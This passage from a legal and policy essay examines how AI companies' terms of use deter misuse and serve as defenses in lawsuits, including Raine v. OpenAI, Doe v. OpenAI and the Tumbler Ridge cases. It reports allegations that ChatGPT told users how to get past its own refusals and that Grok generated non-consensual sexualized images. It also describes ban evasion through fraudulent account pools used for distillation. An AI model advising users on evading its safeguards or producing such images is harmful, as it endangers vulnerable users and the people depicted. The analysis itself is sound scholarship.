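| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous abuser | $50 | 50% | $5 | $2.50 | yes |
| Business customer | $2,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 | no |
| Academic | $3,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 | no |

Of the three, the abuser is the most likely to get caught and the only one who tries. If he is suspended, he needs only a new email address and a few minutes to open another account, valued at $5 in the table. Even if the company caught him every time, he would still come out $45 ahead. Better detection can stop him from finishing the letter, but it can't deter him from starting it. To deter him, the company would have to make a new account cost him more than $50, perhaps by requiring proof of identity.

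A business that builds its product on the model would lose that product if the provider suspended its account, so even a tiny risk of suspension is enough to deter it from breaking the terms. If suspension would cost the business $500,000, cutting the chance of being caught from 5% to 0.5% would still leave an expected loss of $2,500, which is enough to make it comply.

The academic's decision is closer. Suspension would interrupt her experiments, and she might lose a year's work. Her $3,000 gain is only what the test is worth to her. Suppose that fixing the flaw would save other people $50,000. She doesn't count that benefit, so she doesn't run the test, while the fraudster sends his letter. Several researchers have in fact had accounts suspended.

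Mistaken bans can also weaken deterrence in this model. If a user who follows the rules still has some chance *q* of losing the account, breaking them raises that risk by only *p* − *q*. The user then breaks the rules if *g* > (*p* − *q*) × *s*. Suppose the academic's permitted questions look suspicious enough to give her a 5% chance of a mistaken ban. Breaking the rules then adds an expected loss of 15% of $20,000, or $3,000, which equals her gain from the test. If mistaken bans were any more likely, the threat would no longer deter her. She might also give up on the AI model and study something else.

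People don't really calculate like this. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, concludes that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In the formula, doubling either has the same effect. If Nagin's conclusion carries over to chatbots, companies would do better to make their monitoring visible than to threaten harsher penalties. Visible monitoring wouldn't deter the abuser in the table, though, who has almost nothing to lose.

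The table can't prove that suspension weighs most on legitimate users, because its invented figures guarantee that result. Real losses don't always follow the same pattern. Microsoft lets business customers fix a problem, which makes suspension less likely for them. A professional criminal who has built an automated operation around one account may lose a lot when it closes. Many people who misuse chatbots aren't professionals, and someone who tries a jailbreak out of curiosity may have three years of conversations in the account that they don't want to lose.

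### Whether users know the rules

A threat can't deter someone who doesn't know about it, and very few people read online terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of them spent too little time on it to have read much.

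For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and presented them with its privacy policy and terms of service. About three-quarters chose a quick option that skipped the privacy policy. Participants spent a median of well under a minute on the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. The terms included a clause requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants did not mention it.

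These studies predate the large chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why people would read ChatGPT's terms more carefully. Business customers are more likely to know the rules, because their lawyers may review the contract. This is another reason the threat works better on people with a lot to lose than on anonymous abusers.

Chatbot users can learn some of the rules without reading the terms. When a model refuses a request, the user learns that the company objects to it, and a warning email makes the point more forcefully. Someone who rewords a refused request five times has probably worked out that the company doesn't want it answered, but may not know that they could lose their account for rewording it.

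### Experiments on warnings and rules

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI company's terms, or the threat of losing an account, reduce jailbreaking or other misuse. The closest evidence comes from other online settings.

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues tested a warning on hackers who had broken into computers set up for the study on a university network. After a successful break-in, some computers displayed a banner saying that unauthorized access was illegal and that the system was being monitored, while others displayed nothing. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins, then with 502 computers and 3,768 break-ins.

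The banner made break-ins shorter, but it didn't make them less frequent or make the intruders leave immediately. Among repeated break-ins, the reduction in length was smaller on computers with more bandwidth, which are more useful to an intruder. That fits the model, since it takes a larger threat to outweigh a larger gain.

A later experiment by Alexander Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) supports the same conclusion. A warning made intruders with limited control of the machine less likely to enter commands, but had no such effect on those with full administrator rights.

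In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues tested warnings of account suspension, which are closer to an AI company's usual threat than the banner's legal warning to hackers. They identified about 4,300 Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed someone whose account Twitter had recently suspended. They used accounts set up for the study to send most of these users a public message that pointed out the suspension and warned that the same could happen to them. A control group received no message.

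A single warning reduced the share of hateful tweets by up to 10% over the following week, and the most respectful versions seemed to reduce it by 15% to 20%. The effect had faded after a month. The warnings came from strangers with few followers, so a message from the company might be more effective. But these users risked losing accounts with followers and a history, which would hurt more than losing a free chatbot account opened the day before.

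Rules can also work without much of a threat. J. Nathan Matias ran an experiment on Reddit's science forum, which had 13 million subscribers (*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions*, 2019). In randomly chosen discussions, a comment pinned to the top stated the rules and mentioned the moderators who enforce them. The comment raised newcomers' likelihood of following the rules by more than eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomers who took part by 70% on average.

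Matias's results give some support to the idea that rules teach people how to behave, but they may not apply to chatbot misuse. The newcomers had come to talk about science and could see other people following the rules, which a person alone with a chatbot can't. Someone who wants a fake bank letter also already knows that fraud is forbidden.

It also matters when people see the rules. Maimon's intruders saw the banner during the break-in, and the newcomers on Reddit could see the rules at the top of the discussion before they commented. AI companies put most of their rules in a document that users accept once and may never open. When Twitter's software flagged a reply as offensive, Twitter asked the user to reconsider before posting it. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico found that people who received these messages posted 6% fewer offensive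 tweets than a control group. A chatbot could show a similar message when a user rewords a refused request.

OpenAI and Anthropic could test whether such warnings work on their own users. They already send warnings, so they could vary the wording at random, mention suspension in only some messages, and compare what users do over the next few months. They would also need to look for new accounts, or they might mistake a user who had switched accounts for one who had reformed.

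### Coming back under another name

The best evidence about people who return after a ban comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases show what happens when someone is determined to keep using the model, but they don't represent typical misuse, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or novel.

One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake political news, including at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories aimed at rural voters. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the people responsible to try again, and has built detection tools based on their habits. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender's activity on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. A ban by one company doesn't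 prevent someone from using another company's model.

Other people avoid the threat of suspension by using somebody else's account. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole a customer's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Suspending that account sooner would have stopped the thieves for a while, but the customer would have lost access too. The network in Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys avoided the threat in the same way.

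The largest operations were attempts to copy Claude through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Firms commonly do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude and doesn't offer Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The companies got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

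A ban works more like a fee when the user can come back. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. If a fake account cost $5 (an invented price) and Anthropic eventually banned every one, the bans would have added less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. These companies also had no legitimate access to lose, since Anthropic already refused to sell to them.

Publicly naming the three companies didn't stop them either. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three it had named in February. It had attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in the first report, and now attributed 12.1 million to it in two weeks of July. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

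Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It used two pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Technical defenses had more effect on another of the seven, Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

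Scholars call this deterrence by denial, because it discourages people by making success unlikely. In the formula, it reduces *g* without changing the penalty. It can therefore work on someone who doesn't care about losing an account, although in Zhipu's case it moved the problem elsewhere. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. None of the company's reports attributes a comparable effect to its bans.

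These copiers are large companies with more money and patience than almost any other banned user. The reports don't show how often ordinary people return after a ban, and Anthropic's appeal figures are only weak evidence. Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. Many of the users who didn't appeal may have accepted that they broke the rules, or never intended to keep the account.

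Companies can make it harder for suspended users to return by verifying identities, but fraudsters often pose as legitimate users. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine academics now have to pass the same checks.

### The best case for the terms

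The terms can influence people who haven't decided whether to break them, even if they deter few determined abusers. Anthropic says its usage policy is meant to promote responsible use as well as to prevent harm, and Matias's experiment suggests that a clearly stated rule can do this. Such a rule may be most useful inside a business. An engineer whose manager wants to bypass a safeguard can point to the contract and say that the company might lose access to the model, which is much easier than arguing about ethics.

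The terms also let a company remove people quickly and lawfully. A customer who has paid for a year could otherwise argue that cutting them off early was a breach of contract. In the EU, the rules matter even if the company has reserved broad discretion, because the Digital Services Act, which covers ChatGPT and parts of Claude.ai, requires companies to state in their terms what restrictions they place on users' content. Companies generally also have to give reasons when they suspend someone for breaking those rules, and a published rule gives the user something specific to challenge on appeal.

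Suspending an account quickly is useful even if the person eventually comes back. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account being used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The project was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that its operators had carried out later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets. Several of the influence operations also lost their accounts before they had found an audience. A lawsuit would have taken months, whereas the terms let Anthropic act as soon as it was satisfied that someone had broken them, without having to identify the person or prove a loss.

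## How the terms are used when an injured person sues the company

When someone sues a company over harm connected with its chatbot, the company can point to a rule in its terms that the user broke and argue that the harm came from misuse rather than a defect in the product. Lawyers call this a misuse defense. OpenAI raised it in 2025 against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April.

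### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam had talked to ChatGPT for months. In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25. It doubted that anyone could attribute the death to a "cause", but listed as possible factors "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. It pointed to three rules: users under 18 needed a parent's consent, nobody was allowed to bypass ChatGPT's protective measures, and nobody was allowed to use it for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*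 notes that the last rule came from the usage policies. OpenAI also relied on the clause that limits its liability, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

Lawyers write such lists broadly, because a defendant that leaves a defense out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later. OpenAI's other arguments didn't rely on the terms. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The referrals could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards were working but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

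The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and, as Carrier Management (2025) reported, accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The parents allege that ChatGPT suggested how Adam could get past its refusals. If a jury believes them, OpenAI will have blamed Adam for breaking a rule when he was following ChatGPT's advice. The consent rule depended mostly on teenagers' honesty while Adam was using ChatGPT, because OpenAI announced its parental controls only after the family sued.

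No verdict or published ruling on the misuse defense appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Misuse that a company should expect

Breaking a product's rules doesn't automatically defeat a claim, because manufacturers are legally expected to plan for some misuse. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

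In Moran v. Fabergé (1975), a teenage girl in Maryland tried to scent a lit candle by pouring Fabergé cologne on it. The cologne caught fire and burned her friend. Fabergé had surely never intended anyone to do this, but Maryland's highest court upheld the jury's verdict against the company. It was enough that Fabergé could foresee its flammable cologne ending up near a flame, even if it couldn't foresee that particular experiment.

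A written ban can therefore work against the company that wrote it. OpenAI can hardly call suicidal use of ChatGPT unforeseeable when its own policy mentions it. It can hardly call bypassing safeguards unforeseeable either, since companies only ban this because they expect people to try it. OpenAI could fairly reply that it shouldn't be worse off for telling people what not to do, and courts do give manufacturers credit for warnings. But a rule in a document that almost nobody reads isn't much of a warning, and American courts generally don't accept a warning in place of a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted.

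This all assumes that a chatbot is a product, which companies dispute. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, another case about a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still make arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Losing the autonomy defense makes blaming the user more attractive.

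### Causation and shared fault

Causation may be a bigger obstacle for the Raines than anything in the terms. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the deceased person's own act, which broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court held that if a defendant was merely careless, the family had to show that the carelessness produced an impulse the person couldn't control. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family only had to show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that its duty to a chatbot user is no greater than a pastor's duty to someone he counsels.

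The parents can reply that the pastors in Nally hadn't designed and sold a product. They also amended their complaint in October 2025 to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had weakened its safeguards against self-harm before Adam died. Intentional misconduct is harder to prove than carelessness, but proving it would help them with causation and the liability cap.

If the family proves causation, OpenAI can still use the violations of its terms to reduce what it pays. California courts have compared the fault of the two sides since 1975, and have done so in defective-product cases since Daly v. General Motors (1978). If a jury values a family's loss at $5 million and puts 20% of the fault on the person who died, the company pays $4 million.

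To decide an injured person's share of the blame, a jury asks whether they took reasonable care, not only whether they broke the company's rule. It judges a child against other children of the same age and experience. A 35-year-old who spends a week defeating a chatbot's refusals will probably get a larger share of the blame than a teenager who accepts its suggestion. Some courts also refuse to blame suicidal patients for an act that a hospital had a duty to prevent. A family could ask for the same treatment if it proves the company had taken on a similar duty.

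### Caps, releases and the family's own claim

If a court enforced it, the cap in OpenAI's terms would matter far more than a 20% reduction, because it would reduce the $5 million in the example to $100 for someone with a free account.

A liability cap probably won't be enforced in a product liability case. The California Supreme Court decided in Vandermark v. Ford (1964) that a manufacturer can't use a contract to disclaim strict liability, which is liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness. California law also stops companies from contracting out of liability for fraud or willful injury, and in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw (2025) the same court held that this rule covers caps as well as complete exclusions. A cap is more likely to be enforced against an adult who claims only ordinary negligence. Adam was a minor, so his heirs may be able to void the contract.

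His parents also have a claim of their own. American law usually separates what the dead person could have sued for, such as medical bills, from what the family lost through the death. The first claim passes to the estate, subject to any contract that limits it. The wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives, and the parents didn't accept ChatGPT's terms merely because their son did.

Contracts can still affect a wrongful-death claim indirectly. In Eriksson v. Nunnink (2015), a mother had signed a release before her 17-year-old daughter died in a riding competition. A California appeals court held that the release defeated the parents' claim for ordinary negligence because it had removed the coach's duty to protect the girl from the ordinary risks of the sport. OpenAI's terms tell users that they use the service at their own risk, but a teenager who opens a chatbot for help with homework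 has not accepted a risk as specific as falling from a horse, which a family signing a riding release knows can happen.

### The New York Times's prompts

OpenAI had already blamed a claimant's prompts in a copyright case. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for copying its articles, and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing them almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT. It told the court that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results and had broken the terms of use. It also argued that normal people don't use ChatGPT this way. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

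OpenAI used its terms to argue that the examples were unrepresentative, not to seek damages for the breach. The argument is reasonable, because if a model reproduces an article only after thousands of strange requests, ordinary readers are unlikely to use it as a free substitute for a subscription. But it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI copied the articles to train the model, since that copying happened before anyone typed a prompt.

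In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead, including one that OpenAI had asked him to dismiss, that it contributed to infringement by its users. He didn't treat the alleged breach of the terms as a reason to throw the case out, and he left the question of what the prompts prove for later stages. The Times and other publishers then asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, partly to rebut OpenAI's accusation that they had used hacking to manufacture their evidence. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand the conversations over, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A company that argues that its model gives a certain answer only to users who break the terms should expect a request for other users' conversations.

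### The people in Grok's pictures

People who appear in AI-generated images often haven't used the product, so the company can't accuse them of misusing it and can only blame the users. Several people are suing xAI, now called SpaceXSI, arguing that it should be held responsible for what Grok produces. Ashley St. Clair's lawyers argue that Grok isn't a reasonably safe product. The plaintiffs in the San José class action also blame the company for sexualized images that they say Grok made of them.

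Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing xAI in London. Users had generated sexualized images of her, including a video that showed someone drugging her before a sexual assault. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and blames the way the company designed and trained Grok. In June, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for images its users generate.

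SpaceXSI denies liability in a written defense dated October 29 that relies partly on its terms, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It left others up, and argues that reasonable people would recognize those as fictitious, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

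Asato never agreed to be bound by Grok's terms on which pictures of her are acceptable, and an English court will apply its own test. Claiming that the images were obviously fake may not help SpaceXSI much either, because the Court of Appeal held in McKennitt v Ash (2006) that information can be private whether it is true or false. But that case concerned a book about a singer's life, and SpaceXSI can argue that an implausible picture reveals no information about anybody.

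On data protection, SpaceXSI argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". This is close to a misuse defense, because it makes the user responsible for what the model did. Asato says that the company admits to rewriting users' requests to add graphic details, taking images from the internet and publishing the results from an account it controls. If that summary is accurate, the company supplied much of the picture, even though the idea came from users. Reuters also found in February that users didn't have to trick Grok into producing sexualized images, which it kept doing even when they told it that the subjects hadn't consented.

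Besides compensation, Asato has asked for an order that would make the company build permanent technical measures into Grok to prevent manipulated images of her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the request in July. SpaceXSI says she isn't entitled to such an order. It would protect her even against users who have never read the terms or don't care about them, but the company would have to recognize her in requests that may not name her.

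### Doe v. OpenAI and the restored account

Enforcing the terms can also create liability, because a company that investigates a user learns things about him. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says that OpenAI learned about her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, in this way. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 9 in San Francisco, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After the couple separated, he allegedly used it to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

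In August 2025, OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. According to Doe, a member of the safety team reviewed it the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake, and restored his access without a warning or restriction. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but did nothing.

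Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. By April he was about to be released because of a procedural failure.

These are allegations, and Doe doesn't have the chat logs. Her lawyers rely on reports and emails that the man sent her, including his correspondence with OpenAI. The reviewer may have had information that made the flag look like a false alarm.

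The first claim in her lawsuit is negligent entrustment. The usual example is someone who lends a car to a friend he knows is drunk. Her case is similar because OpenAI could take the account away under its terms, and the flag gave it a reason to. Without the flag, OpenAI could have said it knew nothing about him. OpenAI could still object that giving someone access to software isn't like handing over a car.

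In her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe also asked for an emergency order that would keep the man out of his account and every other OpenAI product, and make OpenAI ensure that he hadn't opened new accounts. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered that his accounts stay suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to keep him out.

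The order raises a free-speech problem that an ordinary suspension doesn't. The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out that the First Amendment doesn't stop OpenAI from cutting the man off, but it does restrict a judge, who is part of the government. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. That law covered a whole class of people, though, while this order covers one man accused of serious threats. OpenAI mentioned the man's speech rights at the hearing.

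Doe has to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. She could not simply have sued to enforce the usage policy, because it is part of a contract between OpenAI and its users, and outsiders can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A federal court in California is considering the same question in 41 lawsuits over the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, and she had opened another.

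The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province. In September, Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the province was suing over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities. The premier, David Eby, blamed 30 of the suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

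The main dispute is over what OpenAI's staff knew. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the first account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral. Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. It argued that they involve local policing, mental health care and gun regulation, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They say British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with little more than funeral costs, so the location could determine how much they receive.

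McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI asked the judge on November 18 to dismiss all 41 suits on two further grounds. Without relying on the terms, the company argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that it had no duty to warn anyone.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. The rule comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which a student told his therapist that he planned to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, and Nally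 supports the company's position, since the pastors in that case weren't licensed therapists either. But a court could find a duty on other grounds, because OpenAI chose to monitor conversations for threats, had people assess this case, and could easily have called the police.

People who start protecting others and do it carelessly can also be liable, but usually only if their carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on them. Closing an account doesn't obviously make a user more dangerous, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was watching. Doe has a better argument, if her allegations are true, because she asked for help and OpenAI promised to act.

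On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's chat logs secret and ordered them released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to present any bypassing as her own act against its wishes. This would be the second case, after Raine, in which plaintiffs blame the chatbot for the workaround.

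Even if OpenAI loses, it may not have to pay all the damages. Under California law, a defendant pays only its own share of damages for things like grief and pain, even if the other wrongdoer can't pay. In Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for a bar customer's injuries to his attacker and 20% to the bar, so the bar had to pay only 20% of such damages. If a jury assigned 75% of the fault for a death to an attacker who had also died, the victim's family might never receive that share of the damages for their grief.

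### Whether it is safer not to look

In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has a harder time claiming ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases because it had closed the shooter's account. A cynical lawyer might advise a company to monitor users less so that it knows less about what they plan.

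Early online services had the same problem. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a New York court held that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it enforced content guidelines, which made it more like a publisher than a bookshop. A competitor that moderated nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what other people post and for removing material in good faith. It isn't clear that the law protects an AI company from liability for what its own model writes.

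Courts can avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a reasonable company would have known, instead of only what the defendant knew. A company that ignored obvious warning signs would then be no better off than one that investigated them. But this standard would pressure companies to read more private conversations and call the police more often, including about novelists and people with dark thoughts who would never hurt anyone.

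Governments can sue without any of these difficulties over agreement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate but coordinated suits that eight American states filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The Supreme Court held in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement doesn't bind a federal agency that never signed it. By the same reasoning, a clause that a teenager accepted doesn't bind a state attorney general.

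### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make liability caps and disclaimers largely useless against people who suffer physical injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must put it into effect through national laws. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that companies are still disputing in American courts. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

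A claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the directive's preamble includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children. The preamble also states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A ban on self-harm like the one OpenAI cited in Raine would therefore be less useful as a defense in Europe.

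The directive bars a company from using a contract term to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap has no effect on a claim under these rules. A court can still reduce the award, even to zero, if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. If somebody else's act contributed, the company remains fully liable to the injured person, though it can try to recover money from the other wrongdoer.

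Suppose a defective chatbot helps a user injure a stranger in Lyon. The company can't reduce the stranger's compensation by arguing that the user broke the clause against bypassing safeguards. The stranger still has to prove that the chatbot was defective, which is harder if the user spent weeks defeating well-designed safeguards. If the user had injured himself instead, the same breach might count as his fault and reduce or eliminate his compensation.

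Getting evidence is often the hardest part of suing, because the company holds the logs. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses or invasions of privacy alone. The woman who lost $5,000 to a fake bank letter couldn't use them even if she lived in Paris. Someone in Asato's position could use them only in the EU, and only if the images had caused a medically recognized psychological injury. They don't apply in Britain, which has left the EU and still has its own law based on the 1985 directive.

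Timing may cause disputes too. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, and ChatGPT and Claude have been available for years. But the preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly released, even if the change came through a software update. Companies replace their models so often that most users will probably be using a covered version soon.

### American bills on liability waivers

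In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar proposal, the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems and let injured people sue in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit a company's liability. New York lawmakers introduced a narrower bill the same year, Senate Bill 5668, which would make businesses liable for certain harmful or misleading answers from their chatbots. Telling customers that they were talking to a machine wouldn't be enough to avoid liability. Neither bill appears to have become law.

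A ban on waivers would help adult users most, because courts are most likely to enforce a cap against them. The ban wouldn't by itself stop a company from arguing that a user caused the harm or shared the blame, because those arguments come from general law, not the contract. It also wouldn't help strangers much, since no waiver binds them and their main problem is proving that the company owed them any duty.

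### Who bears the loss

The American column in this table describes the likely position in California, assuming the claimant can prove a defect or carelessness. The European column covers claims under the new directive.

| Claimant | Do the terms bind the claimant? | Who probably bears the loss in California | Who probably bears it under the EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injured adult user | Yes, if the company proves agreement | The user bears a share for any fault, and nearly everything if only ordinary negligence is proved and the cap holds | The company, less a share for the user's fault |
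| Injured user under 18 | Yes, until the minor cancels the contract | The company, less a share for fault judged by the standards of that age | The company, less a share for the user's fault |
| Family of a user who died | Not for their own claim, though a clear release by the user may limit it | The company if the family proves causation, less a share for the user's fault | The company, less a share for the user's fault; national law decides which relatives can claim |
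| Stranger whom a user physically injures | No | The stranger, unless the company owed a duty; even then, the user's share of damages for pain or grief may go unpaid | The company, with no reduction for what the user did |
| Stranger who loses only money | No | Usually the stranger, if the fraudster has disappeared | The directive doesn't apply |
| Person shown in a fake sexual image | Not through the user's agreement, though the person's own account may affect where they can sue | Unsettled, while the cases against xAI continue | The company, but only for medically recognized psychological harm |

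## What the terms do to independent safety research

To find out whether a safeguard works, someone has to try to get past it. A chatbot that refuses a blunt request for a fake bank letter may still write one for a person who keeps trying, and testers worry about that person. An anti-bypass clause forbids such attempts, so a tester who does the job properly will usually break the contract unless the company has given permission.

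Companies test their own models, and some invite outsiders to test them before release, but independent researchers still find flaws that these tests miss. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including safeguards that worked poorly in less common languages. They also complain that outsiders mostly can't reproduce a company's internal tests, so the public has to take the results on trust.

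### Telling a tester from an abuser

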